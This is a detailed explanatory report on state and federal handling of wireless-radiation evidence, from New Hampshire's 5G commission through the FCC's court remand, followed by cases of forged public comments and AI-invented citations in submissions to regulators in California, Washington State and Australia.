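In August 2021 a federal appeals court told the FCC to justify its limits better, and Abrami argued that the state might have to step in until the FCC did so. He told Communications Daily (*NH 5G Commission Chair Writing RF Safety Bill*, 2021) that he would file a bill requiring antennas to stand 1,600 feet (about 490 metres) from anywhere people might be, including pavements, with yearly measurements at each site. He left out most of the commission's proposals because he expected even a short bill to be hard to pass. Ricciardi,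 by then a state senator, would not commit to the bill before seeing its text. The bill probably never became law. When Friedman praised the commission to Maine's legislators in March 2023, he described its creation and report but mentioned no resulting New Hampshire law, which would have been his best argument.

The report itself spread much further. Doucette's email urged readers to use "this official report as a springboard" for laws elsewhere, and within days it was part of the public comment before Vick's county health commission. In Maine, Friedman, who chairs an environmental group, called the report "a great jumping off spot" for a proposed study of 5G's effects on wildlife and children. He gave the committee a packet containing both the report and a flyer with the fringe suggestion that human radiation warms the climate by interfering with cloud formation.

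Doucette also testified for the Maine proposal. She told the committee that she had helped New Hampshire pass its law, and recommended the commission's report as a roadmap. She submitted a fact sheet, Massachusetts for Safe Technology's *EMF Points of Confusion vs. Fact*, which describes the commission's work as the only independent investigation by any US government. But she had coached the New Hampshire bill's author, and another supporter of the bill had voted on the findings. As with the European texts on electromagnetic sensitivity, a small group's claim was endorsed by an official body and then presented as outside confirmation.

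Later accounts of the report tended to leave out the dissent. According to a notice at the front of the report, members agreed only to its filing, and this should not be read as any member's or agency's endorsement of a position on 5G. The University of New Hampshire's *Overview of New Hampshire Commission* (2021), a set of slides, nevertheless states that the commission's "overarching conclusion" is that wireless radiation poses a significant threat to health and the environment.

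### Oregon's law on wireless exposure in schools

Early in 2019, Oregon legislators were considering three bills on wireless radiation (Street Roots, 2019). The first draft of one, *Relating to exposure to radiation in schools in this state* (Oregon Legislative Assembly), would have required the education department to write a statement for schools to hand out on the potential health risks of wireless networks, before anyone had reviewed the evidence. Legislators dropped that requirement from the version they passed in June, *Senate Bill 283* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2019). It required the Oregon Health Authority to review "peer-reviewed, independently funded" studies of microwave radiation, particularly from wireless networks in schools, and report by 2 January 2021. If the authority identified harmful exposure, the education department would have to recommend ways for schools to reduce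 it.

The Act included no money for the study, although the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 283 -6 Staff Measure Summary* describes an amendment that would have provided $10,000. Two graduate students and two members of the authority's staff, a toxicologist and a radiation specialist, did the study.

*Wireless technology health risks report* (Hamade, Buchalter and colleagues, 2020) describes its method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The reviewers searched PubMed and IEEE Xplore for papers in English published between January 1993 and 24 April 2020. They included research on people exposed to frequencies of roughly 1.6 to 30 gigahertz, which they took to cover phones and Wi-Fi, and excluded experiments on animals and cells and studies of workers with high exposures. The PubMed search on cancer produced 176 papers. The reviewers cut these to 46 by applying filters and reading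 titles and abstracts, then added 51 more, mostly or entirely from the reference lists of the first group.

| Subject | Studies reviewed |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 97 |
| Other physical effects | 52 |
| Mental health | 21 |
| Sleep | 30 |
| Total | 200 |

Only nine of the cancer studies concerned children, and six of those involved exposures unlike those in a classroom. Some studies linked long-term phone use to brain cancers, but more found no link, and most relied on people's memories of their phone use. In one study that came close to the legislators' question, researchers measured the fields in Turkish schools, surveyed 2,150 pupils, and found no association between a school's field level and pupils' symptoms.

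Hamade and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that radiation exposure in schools is associated with harm, and that more research was needed. They found good evidence linking time spent on screens and phones to poorer sleep and mental health, though the cause could be the content or the light. This was probably the most useful finding for schools, but the Act dealt only with radiation, so the education department had no duty to act on it.

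### What the critics found in the drafts

Campaigners objected first to the missing animal research. *Scientists and Public Health Experts Request a Retraction*, a letter to the governor and legislative leaders, said the review would not pass peer review without animal and cell studies. The Environmental Working Group (EWG) asked the Oregon Health Authority to revise its work to include them. The authority replied in *SB 283 Legislative Report Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) that it had no funding and had prioritized the most relevant studies. It added a summary of the National Toxicology Program experiment. That experiment used such high doses that including it would probably not have changed a conclusion about classroom Wi-Fi, but readers of the original review would not have known it existed.

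The authority's handling of funding is harder to defend. Legislators had asked for independently funded studies, and officials decided that "independent" covered all original research on people, whoever paid for it. They promised to list each study's funding instead. Forbes (2021), in *Oregon Health Authority Condemned by Scientists For Scrubbing Report on Wireless Hazards*, counted 27 industry-funded studies and found that the tables obscured the industry funding of 21.

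Daniel Forbes was an openly hostile critic, but he worked from the successive drafts. The first draft stated that the phone industry had jointly funded a British study of childhood cancer near masts. André Ourso, an administrator, wrote in the margin of the second that "we may get questions that this is not an independent study", and the third draft omitted the statement. The third draft also added the main finding on schools to the summary, without the tracked changes that marked edits in the other drafts.

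Forbes gave the most attention to two tallies that Ali Hamade, the lead author, deleted from the first draft. One counted 33 studies that suggested harmful effects and 19 that did not. The other, on mental health, was 13 to 7. Hamade had a reasonable case for deleting them, because counting studies gives a weak survey the same weight as a good experiment, and most of the mental health papers measured phone use, not radiation. But the reviewers had published no rule for turning 200 mixed studies into one conclusion, so readers cannot tell whether he removed the tallies because they were misleading or because they were inconvenient.

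All four named reviewers worked for the authority, and two of them read the text after it was finished. Michael Dembrow, who chaired the Senate's education committee, told Forbes that the result was "more like a memo" and that legislators should hear both the critics and the authority. At the committee's September 2021 meeting, Ourso (2021) acknowledged in *Senate Bill 283 Report Overview* that the review had left out animal studies and missed some research on people.

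### Choosing people or fixing a method

The campaign behind the bill influenced the New Hampshire commission's questions, membership and list of speakers. Members never had to say what evidence would count. An appendix to their report offers a "sampling" of studies. To support keeping antennas away from homes, they reprinted the conclusion of an Israeli study that found 8 cancers in one year among 622 people living near a mast, without asking whether so few cases could be due to chance. The commission needed a written standard for evidence, and a rule that anyone who had testified for the bill, or whose own theory was in dispute, could speak but not vote.

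A protocol, or set of rules for finding and judging studies, stops reviewers from picking papers one at a time, but they can still choose convenient rules. Oregon's cancer search left out the word "radiofrequency" and rejected any PubMed record containing "oncology", "screening" or "imaging", which are common words in cancer research. This looks like haste rather than design, since the reviewers recovered many papers from reference lists. The authority also decided by itself what "independent" meant, and according to Forbes it had earlier helped to weaken the bill. It could have published the protocol before starting, as careful reviewers do, and then invited comments on a draft, as the French agency ANSES did in its work on electromagnetic sensitivity. It could also have used outside reviewers at little cost.

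The public's role also differed. In New Hampshire, campaigners helped shape the questions and supplied witnesses and a voting member. Oregon's Act did not provide for public input, and the published method has no step for studies that outsiders send in. A protocol could easily include one. Reviewers would test these studies against the same rules as the rest and list the reason for any rejection.

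Both states published enough for outsiders to criticize their processes. New Hampshire printed the dissent and released detailed minutes, which show how members questioned Swanson. Oregon published its search terms, so anyone can rerun the search and count what it missed. Oregon's conclusion is more reliable, mainly because larger reviews by other bodies agree with it, not because of how the authority reached it.

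Reviewers following a protocol are better than a commission at establishing what the studies show, and a research office that serves the whole legislature could do that work with some distance from both the campaigners and the agency. How much a state should spend to avoid an unproven risk is a political question, and a commission that includes legislators is well placed to debate it. Oregon's Act made the education department's duty depend on the authority's finding on harm, so Hamade and colleagues' conclusion ended the matter for schools without that debate. New Hampshire's commission did debate the question and made 15 recommendations, but no official had a duty to answer them.

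## Wireless radiation at the US communications regulator: the duty to answer comments

Neither New Hampshire nor Oregon could change how much radiation an antenna may emit. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) 180 days to make rules on the environmental effects of radio emissions and, as the New Hampshire minority pointed out, stopped states and towns from overriding them on health grounds. Residents still raise health objections to proposed antennas, but local officials' hands are "largely tied", according to Best Best & Krieger's *FCC Takes Action on Wireless RF Emissions Standards*. Because Congress left these rules to the FCC, campaigners who might have written to a committee write to the FCC instead.

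Congress also decided how the FCC must treat public comments. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can overturn an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious", and judges apply that standard to agencies that disregard significant comments without giving a reason.

### The inquiry of 2013

In March 2013 the FCC opened a notice of inquiry, a step before any proposed rule, in which an agency asks whether it should change anything. Carrier Management (2013) reported that officials called it a routine review and saw no reason to think the 1996 limits inadequate. The FCC still asked whether the limits were right, particularly for children; what to tell consumers about reducing exposure; whether to add precautions for equipment that already met the limits; and how to test phones and masts. It cited new engineering standards and the 2011 "possibly carcinogenic" classification as reasons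 for asking, and promised to rely heavily, though not exclusively, on federal health agencies.

The FCC received more than 1,000 comments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Divided D.C. Circuit Remands FCC Retention of 1996 RF Limits*, and the record grew to over 10,500 pages. About 200 people wrote that they or their relatives had "radiation sickness", a mainly neurological set of symptoms that overlaps with electromagnetic sensitivity. The American Academy of Pediatrics asked for limits that accounted for children and pregnant women. The cities of Boston and Philadelphia and the California Medical Association also commented. The record included the BioInitiative report and material from the Council of Europe. Some commenters wanted the limits raised, according to the decision as quoted in Free State Foundation's *FCC Reaffirms RF Emissions Standards* (2019).

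In March 2019 the FCC asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) whether its limits on radiofrequency exposure needed to change. An FDA official replied a month later that the evidence did not support the claim that exposure at or below the limits harms people. The commissioners then closed the inquiry in a decision adopted on 27 November and released on 4 December. All five voted for it, according to *FCC Upholds Existing Radiofrequency Exposure Standards*. The summary in the FCC's *Human Exposure to Radiofrequency Electromagnetic Fields* (2020) states that they found "no appropriate basis" for changing the limits, but it deals mostly with simpler rules on which transmitters need an exposure check.

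The commissioners dismissed most of the comments in one sentence, writing that the "vast majority of filings were unscientific". That was probably a fair description of most of the letters. The commissioners acknowledged that some filings contained research, but found that it did not make a persuasive case. They did not explain to the people who had sent it in what was wrong with it.

Environmental Health Trust sued the FCC in January 2020, along with another group and two individuals. Two of the Trust's speakers had addressed the New Hampshire commission. Children's Health Defense, which also campaigns against vaccines, sued in February with several doctors and other individuals. Its chair, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was one of the lawyers on the joint briefs.

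### Which comments need an answer

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, decided the combined case, *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission*, by two votes to one on 13 August 2021. Judge Robert Wilkins first noted, in the FCC's favour, that judges defer heavily to an agency that declines to start making a rule, and even more heavily on a technical subject. But the agency's decision must still be "reasoned".

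Wilkins applied a test from an earlier case, under which an agency need not answer every comment, "only those that can be thought to challenge a fundamental premise". The FCC's premise was that exposure below its limits does no harm. Commenters had submitted studies reporting effects on memory, sperm and the nervous system below those limits. If the studies were right, the premise was wrong, so the FCC had to explain why they had not changed its mind.

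The test depends on what would follow if a comment were correct. The number of people who make the same point does not matter, which limits what a campaign can gain from template letters or falsely signed comments. A comment also does not have to be correct. The majority's examples included the BioInitiative report, which the dissenting judge called "widely discredited". Under this test, an agency may have to reply to a poor report, but it can briefly explain why the report is poor.

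The FCC told the court that it had replied to the comments by citing three FDA statements. The majority compared these with the explanation in a 1987 case about show horses. The agriculture secretary had refused to tighten his rules on the chains that trainers fasten to horses' front legs, explaining in two sentences that he had reviewed the studies and believed the existing rules worked best. The court found this insufficient. FDA officials likewise said they had looked at "the totality" of the evidence and gave a conclusion, but no reasons that a judge could examine.

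The FCC also argued that no health agency had expressed concern about its limits. The majority answered that an agency's silence does not show whether it has considered the evidence. The FCC added that no commenter had proposed a workable alternative limit. The judges might have accepted this if the inquiry had been only about limits, but the FCC had also asked about consumer information and extra precautions, neither of which requires a new limit.

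### What the FCC had answered and what it had not

| Subject | What the FCC offered in 2019 | The majority's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Specific reasons for setting aside two animal studies | Adequate |
| Other harm to health | General FDA statements | Inadequate |
| Children | An FDA statement, and a claim that phone tests are conservative for children too | Inadequate |
| Phone testing | The large safety margin in the limits | Inadequate |
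| Long-term exposure, pulsed signals and technology since 1996 | No discussion | Inadequate |
| Wildlife and the environment | No discussion | Inadequate |

On cancer, the commissioners had explained why the National Toxicology Program's results in rats and mice did not apply to people. They gave much the same reasons as the Australian committee, such as the high whole-body doses, and added that the animals were exposed for longer than people are. They also cited ICNIRP's detailed critique of that study and a similar Italian one. The explanation took two footnotes, which suggests that answering the other subjects would not have been a great burden.

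The commissioners did not mention the "possibly carcinogenic" classification, although the FCC had specifically asked for comments on it in 2013. Wilkins wrote that the omission "does not epitomize reasoned decision making", but excused it because "possibly carcinogenic" did not flatly contradict the FCC's conclusion.

Several of the failures followed from the first. The FCC tests phones against a mannequin's head and up to 2.5 centimetres from its body. Critics objected that people carry phones in their pockets. The commissioners replied that a phone that exceeded the limits in normal use would still be safe, because the limits include a wide safety margin. But the margin is wide only if weak fields are harmless, which was the point in dispute.

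The FCC's failure to address environmental harm was the hardest to excuse, because one of the warnings came from another part of the government. In 2014 the Interior Department wrote to the Commerce Department about the effect of radiation from communication towers on migratory birds, and described the heating criterion behind the FCC's limits as "nearly 30 years out of date". The commissioners did not mention the letter, although they claimed to have considered the views of other federal agencies. The court's majority wrote that the FCC was free to find the evidence on birds too weak, but "should have said something".

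The petitioners lost their other arguments. The judges declined to consider whether people who report electromagnetic sensitivity have rights under disability law, because no commenter had raised the question clearly enough for the FCC to know it had to answer. Boston and Philadelphia had come closest, by noting that an earlier court had left open whether the condition counts as a disability. Commenters therefore have to spell out an argument to be owed an answer, which is easier for organisations with lawyers. The judges also held that the FCC had not needed to carry out an environmental review before closing its inquiry.

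### The dissent

Judge Karen Henderson agreed with her colleagues about cancer but would have rejected the petitions entirely. She argued that the majority had relied on five tentative articles from an enormous record. In one, she counted 31 human studies that found no significant effect on behaviour and 20 that found one, including at least four that found improvements. Another reported that 93 of 100 studies had found a kind of chemical stress in cells. Henderson doubted how many of those studies had used levels below the American limits, partly because she считered ICNIRP's limit much higher. She overstated the gap, because the ICNIRP figure she used, 2 watts per kilogram, is for the head and trunk, where the American figure is 1.6.

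She noted that the Interior Department had conceded in its letter that nobody had yet done an independent field study in North America on tower radiation and migratory birds. She also thought it reasonable for the FCC to rely on the FDA, because Congress had made the FDA responsible for radiation from electronic products. She asked what the Commission was supposed to do, since it has no power to make the FDA write a longer answer and no expertise of its own in biology.

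The majority had a good reply to Henderson on the evidence. It said her explanation "likely would have sufficed" if the commissioners had written it themselves. A court reviews the reasons an agency gave at the time, and neither the agency's lawyers nor a sympathetic judge can supply better ones afterwards. Her question about expertise is harder, but the majority pointed to a workable model. When the federal alcohol regulator had to judge a company's health claims, it consulted the FDA, went through the FDA's analysis of each study and explained why it agreed. The FCC could have asked the FDA or someone else for a similar analysis.

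### How each side described the ruling

The judges took "no position in the scientific debate" and did not find the limits unsafe. They left the limits in force, sent the decision back to the FCC for a proper explanation, and set no deadline.

Both sides claimed victory, according to Communications Daily's *Divided DC Circuit Remands 2019 RF Order to FCC*. Devra Davis, the president of Environmental Health Trust, said that the court had "upheld the rule of law" and added, without support in the ruling, that phones would have been banned years ago if they were a drug. The industry association CTIA said that the court "expressly upholds" the FCC's finding that phones and networks do not cause cancer. The judges had found only that the FCC had adequately explained that finding, and CTIA's statement did not mention the harms on which the FCC had lost.

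*Recommendations to the NTIA Modernizing United States Spectrum Policy* (Scarato and Masri, 2023), a later set of slides for a meeting with a federal agency, correctly stated that the court wanted an explanation. Its list of what the FCC had to explain was mostly right, but it added the developing brain and the reproductive system, which the judges cited as examples of the evidence but did not include in their instructions.

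Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine thought the FCC could satisfy the court "rather easily" by adopting the reasons that Henderson and the agency's own lawyers had given. But Michael Marcus, a former FCC engineer, told Communications Daily that the subject was a "no win" for the agency, which had too few staff working on it.

### Five years later

The FCC had issued no updated guidelines by January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *RFK Jr. 'Very Concerned' About Cellphone Radiation, Launches Safety Study* (2026). On 1 April, Environmental Health Trust asked the agency to comply with the ruling, Dreid (2026) reported in *Feds Pressed On RFK Jr.'s Call To Study Cell Emission Risks*. The agency had probably still not complied by early December. The petitioners found it easier to win a ruling on the duty to answer comments than to enforce it. Without a deadline to cite, they would have to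 return to court and argue that the delay itself was unlawful.

Meanwhile, the FCC has been trying to speed up network construction. One of its proposals, which would override more state and local permitting rules, drew thousands of comments from people worried about health, many of them using a template from Children's Health Defense. Local governments also opposed the proposal, but they argued that they need permitting powers to keep projects safe. Under the court's test, the template letters raise a single argument, and a reader who sorted the comments by volume could easily miss the local governments' separate one. *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the commissioners voted on 30 September 2026 to roll back environmental reviews of towers and wireless equipment. This will leave fewer occasions to ask about effects on wildlife.

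### The health department's study

In January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which Kennedy had led since 2025, said it was studying electromagnetic radiation and health, as a strategy report from President Trump's Make America Healthy Again Commission had directed. The FDA, which is part of HHS, had taken down web pages that a spokesman said contained "old conclusions about cell phone radiation". The FCC's website still linked to the removed pages. Some FDA and other federal pages that reported no clear harm remained online, according to HealthDay's *HHS Announces New Study of Cellphone Radiation and Health* (2026).

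The commissioners had relied on an FDA web page of this kind in 2019. The judges faulted the FDA's reassurance because it came without reasons. The FDA later withdrew much of it, also without reasons, since the start of a study is not evidence that the old conclusions were wrong. Campaigners quickly used the change. A comment published by the Town of Yorktown (2026), in New York state, included an article in which Miriam Eckenfels of Children's Health Defense called it a sign of "very strong steps in the right direction".

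Kennedy announced the next stage at a Children's Health Defense conference in September. HHS (2026) issued a request for information on 17 September, and the public could respond from 21 September to 21 October. J News Network's *Federal comment period on electromagnetic fields, wireless radiation exposure closes Oct. 21* (2026) reports that the request covered phones, Wi-Fi, 5G, smart meters, wearable devices and satellites. HHS asked about exposure below the current limits, children and pregnant women, testing methods, cumulative exposure and effects on the environment. The court had told the FCC to address largely the same subjects five years earlier. If HHS produced a reasoned analysis, the FCC could rely on it, whatever its conclusion.

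HHS also invited people who believe they have been harmed to describe the suspected source, their symptoms and any change after they reduced their exposure. Kenneth Foster, a bioengineer at the University of Pennsylvania, objected, telling Pappas in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* that a health agency would normally carry out a systematic review, which is very different from asking people what they think happened to them. Answers about reducing exposure cannot rule out a nocebo effect, because people who switch off a router know it is off.

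The testimony could still help HHS decide what to study, as long as HHS does not count it as evidence of cause. Specialist bodies also responded, and the Washington State Department of Health lists its comments on the request in *Federal Rulemaking*.

*RFK Jr. takes step toward renewed electromagnetic radiation rules* (Etzel, 2026) presented the HHS request as a move towards regulation, but the request sets no limits and proposes no rule. HHS could therefore collect thousands of comments and never issue a decision that a court could review. The duty to answer comments applied to the FCC because its commissioners had formally closed their inquiry. Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff who now advises investors, said courts would be unlikely to uphold costly changes if HHS tried to impose them on the industry.

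Kennedy's history with Children's Health Defense and the FCC chairs' industry careers are both reasons for outsiders to check how their agencies choose evidence. Publishing a protocol for that choice before anyone reads the comments would do more to settle doubts than changing personnel.

### The evidence a new decision would have to address

The official scientific position has changed less than the websites. The National Cancer Institute, which is also part of HHS, states that the evidence to date suggests phones do not cause cancer in humans. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is more cautious, stating that "more research is needed" to know whether phones affect health (Stieber, *HHS Says It Will Start Study on Cellphone Radiation*). In April 2026, NIH's *Characterizing Interactions between Biology and Electromagnetic Radiation* invited research on the medical uses and possible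 harms of low-intensity fields.

The World Health Organization has commissioned twelve systematic reviews, including the two on symptoms that critics of electromagnetic sensitivity research attacked. According to Pappas, the reviews found little or no effect on cancers such as glioma, a brain tumour, from exposure below the limits. Results on fertility in laboratory animals varied widely. A separate study published in 2024 followed more than 250,000 phone users and found no increase in brain tumours. Australia's radiation agency, ARPANSA, regards the evidence as reassuring. However, its scientist Ken Karipidis took part in the WHO reviews, so the agency is again partly citing its own work.

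The strongest recent challenge comes from animal studies. Ronald Melnick, a retired government toxicologist, and Joel Moskowitz of the University of California, Berkeley, applied the Environmental Protection Agency's methods for toxic chemicals to the National Toxicology Program's results. They estimated the dose that would cause one extra cancer per 100,000 people and concluded that the limits for eight hours' daily exposure are at least 200 times too high. Environmental Health News' *Study*, a summary from a publisher that also does advocacy, adds that a WHO-commissioned review found "high certainty" that radio waves cause cancer in animals.

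If risk rises in proportion to dose, as such calculations usually assume, the result implies about one extra cancer for every 500 people exposed at the legal limit for eight hours a day. Hardly anyone is exposed at that level over the whole body, so studies of ordinary phone users and flat brain tumour rates do not rule out this risk. But the calculation extrapolates from rats to people, and the FCC's reasons for refusing to do that still apply. Melnick and Moskowitz wrote on behalf of a group of scientists who have long argued that the limits are too weak, which is a reason for other toxicologists to check the paper's assumptions rather than ignore the work.

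The paper is clearly a significant comment, because it challenges the premise of the limits with a number that specialists can test. The FCC's explanation on cancer satisfied the court in 2021, but it predates both this paper and the WHO reviews, so the commissioners would be unwise to reuse it unchanged. ICBE-EMF, the group behind the paper, has also gone back to Congress, writing to the Senate commerce committee in December 2025 and the House energy and commerce committee in January 2026. Those committees oversee the FCC, and Congress could set it a deadline, which the court did not do.

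## False names and invented sources: California, Washington State and Canberra

The judges who reviewed the FCC's radiation decision considered what a comment argued, not who had sent it. In 2017 the same agency received about 22 million comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million of them were fake. Lawmakers now face two problems that news reports tend to lump together as "AI". The first is false names, where a message is sent under the name of someone who did not send it. The second is invented sources, where a real person's submission cites research that does not exist. A campaign can forge names without AI, and a person who signs their own name can repeat a chatbot's mistakes in good faith.

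### Twenty thousand emails to an air regulator

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates smog for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It is a regional regulator rather than a legislature, but its board of 13 elected and appointed members makes rules by public vote under state law. In June 2025 the board considered two rules, developed over nearly two years, to move homes from gas heating to electric. Buyers could still have chosen gas, but manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace, and faced sales targets for electric models. Staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

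The board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this one. The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace them to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology reprinted the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. The company's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that it had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. That would be about one email for every 25 people contacted, which is plausible if the database held people who had joined earlier campaigns.

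Klink did not say who paid for the emails. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the gas utility that opposed the rules. That is a good reason to ask who paid, but it does not show that Sempra did.

Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff became suspicious because of the volume of messages and some odd details. Several messages came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own staff had written. The shared address is weak evidence, since an advocacy platform may well send messages on behalf of its users. The thank-you note suggests that whoever wrote it knew little about the agency, but a real resident could still have agreed to send it.

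The agency's cybersecurity team then contacted 172 of the people named on the comments and asked whether they had sent or authorised them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. The agency rightly said that it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch from so few replies. Even if the five had been a random sample, three denials would be consistent with a false share anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, because someone who has never heard of the rule may delete the question as spam, or may be angry enough to answer when others do not bother. If all 172 had replied, the margin of error would have been under eight percentage points. Staff needed to phone the same people and try repeatedly to reach them, rather than contact more people.

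Clevinger later denied that the company had used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. If he is right, the headline on the reprinted investigation is wrong about the emails, and much of the later debate started from a mistake. His denial covers only whether AI wrote the text, and does not explain why three people had never heard of letters sent in their names.

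The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 on 6 June 2025. It then agreed, by 7 to 4, to consider less stringent options, as Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. The claim is credible because two members changing sides would have reversed the vote, but the board also faced other pressures. The federal prosecutor for the region had warned it that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many critics there spoke about the cost of new appliances and the strain on the power grid, which the board would have heard about even without the emails.

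The same method has turned up elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, delivered by CiviClick, and found that the constituents named on them had not sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a campaign against similar heating rules used another platform, Speak4, and ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments bearing their names. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the oil company gave the money to the group behind that campaign. The group claimed victory when officials recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes.

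In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the Southern California emails. "Californians deserve to know who was behind it", Senator Ben Allen said in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), a release from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules. An investigator with legal powers could demand CiviClick's records of who clicked what and when, which would answer that question far better than another round of emails from the agency.

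### Duplicate sign-ins in Washington State

The dispute in Washington State reached the legislature itself. It was about a tax, not a technology, but the legislature collects the public's positions on every bill through the same website. Anyone can register there as for or against a bill before a hearing without testifying. According to the Seattle radio station KVI, users don't have to prove their identity beyond entering details about themselves and ticking a box to confirm that they are not a bot.

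In February 2026, Washington State legislative committees held hearings on Senate Bill 6346, which proposed a 9.9% tax on yearly income above $1 million. Nearly 62,000 people signed in against it before a Senate hearing, and more than 100,000 did so before the House hearing on 24 February. Both totals were records, according to Washington Senate Republicans' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill*.

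The day before the House hearing, Invest in Washington Now, an advocacy group that supported the tax, alleged widespread fraud. Its organisers counted 37,824 duplicate sign-ins. GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* reports that Victoria Hunt, a senator who had co-sponsored the bill, said somebody had signed her in against it over the weekend. Her case is strong evidence that false sign-ins happened, because her co-sponsorship showed that she supported the bill.

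The count of duplicates is weaker evidence. Two people can share a name, and one person can sign in twice after forgetting the first time, or sign in for each hearing. The count would also miss a forger who used each name once. Even if all 37,824 were false sign-ins against the bill at the House hearing, about 62,000 opponents would remain, as many as in the Senate about two weeks earlier. The supporters did not say whether they thought the false entries were part of a coordinated campaign, according to The Spokesman-Review.

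Republicans attributed the numbers to their own campaign, in which they had publicly asked people to sign in against the bill and posted the running total on Facebook to encourage more. Chris Corry, a deputy leader of the House Republicans, said the caucus's own check had found just over 100,000 opponents, according to Citizen Portal's *GOP leaders decry proposed income tax, point to disputed sign-in irregularities* (2026). One opponent of the tax posted a chart of sign-ins by time of day and suggested that those in favour looked as if somebody outside the state had been hired to make them. Other opponents were amused that the left was calling for identity checks.

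FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* reports that April Berg, who chaired the House committee, opened the hearing by telling members about the manipulation, and that lawmakers of both parties were concerned. Citizen Portal's *Leaders say investigation underway after questionable rapid online sign‑ins* (2026) reports that the chief clerk had received a complaint with specific examples and that the legislature was investigating. The Citizen Portal article is an AI summary of a press conference, and it gives the name of the Speaker of the House, Laurie Jinkins, as "Laura Jones".

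Each side treated the total as a measure of public opinion and argued over its size, but self-selection would have distorted that measure even without false names.

### What legislators notice

The North Carolina commissioners found the false names only because they wrote back. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested how often legislators reply to machine-written letters. In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), they describe sending about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators across the United States in 2020. The emails took positions on six political issues. Students wrote some of them, and GPT-3, a language model released that year, generated the others. Legislators' offices would presumably be less likely to reply to emails they recognized as machine-written.

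The legislators answered about 17% of the human emails and about 15% of the machine-written ones. The difference was not significant on three of the six issues. The overall gap is real but small, so a campaign that sends thousands of letters could easily make up for it by sending more.

GPT-3 is now six years old and writes poorly by current standards. It often lost track of its point or repeated itself, faults that might have given it away, so the experiment probably overstates how well an office could tell the difference today. Replies also don't show whether an email persuaded anyone, since an office may acknowledge every email and a member may read one closely without answering it. And because the researchers sent every email themselves, no real constituent was behind the human-written ones either. Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators notice who composed the text, which matters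 less than whether the person named at the bottom agreed to send it.

### Sources that do not exist

In Australia, people submitted false material under their own names. Senator Richard Colbeck told a hearing in 2024 that a joint parliamentary committee had published a submission containing AI-generated false statements about a third party. The committee's staff did not notice the error, which came to light only when the third party complained that the events described had never happened, according to iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*. The committee then withdrew the submission, although Colbeck said the parts that people had written themselves were sound.

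Colbeck's account resembles, and may describe, a case from late 2023. James Guthrie, an emeritus professor of accounting, had used Google's chatbot Bard to research a submission on the big consulting firms. Bard produced several false allegations against them, and Information Age's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal* reports that he and his colleagues "unreservedly apologised". They were specialists writing about their own subject, so a rule that gives more weight to expert submissions would have favoured theirs.

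Parliamentary privilege makes such errors worse, because a company that a chatbot has falsely accused cannot sue over the submission. It can reply, but only after the accusation has appeared on Parliament's website.

Invented research harms the committee more than any outsider, so perhaps nobody will have a reason to complain about it. Rainforest Reserves Australia, a group known for opposing wind farms in north Queensland, made a submission to the Senate's inquiry into climate and energy misinformation. The Guardian's *Queensland anti-renewables group cited nonexistent papers in inquiry submissions using AI* (2025) reported that the group had cited papers that the supposed publisher said did not exist. Two American academics told the newspaper that the group's account of their work was "100% misleading" and "absurd". One was Naomi Oreskes, a historian who has written about how industries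 manufacture doubt over science, according to Glasswings' blog post *Anti-renewables group uses AI in government inquiry submissions* (2025).

The group's submission writer admitted using AI to answer the newspaper's questions and to help with more than 100 submissions to councils and governments since August 2024, or about seven a month. Committee staff would need far longer to check the references in those submissions than one writer with a chatbot needed to produce the submissions. The group's claims also reached politicians by other routes. National Party leader David Littleproud had publicly celebrated its analysis of the spread of renewable energy the month before.

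The inquiry drew on 247 submissions and 11 days of hearings. According to *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (Downie, 2026), the committee found AI-generated fake content in some of the submissions. The committee's rules for processing submissions had given staff no reason to look for it.

The Guardian followed up on 1 September 2026 with a wider analysis of submissions to federal inquiries. It found at least 39 that misdescribed real research or invented references, according to Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026). Some of the invented studies carried the names of real academics. The count is little guide to how common the problem is, because 39 would be a large share of the submissions to one inquiry like the Senate's but a tiny share of everything the federal parliament receives in a year.

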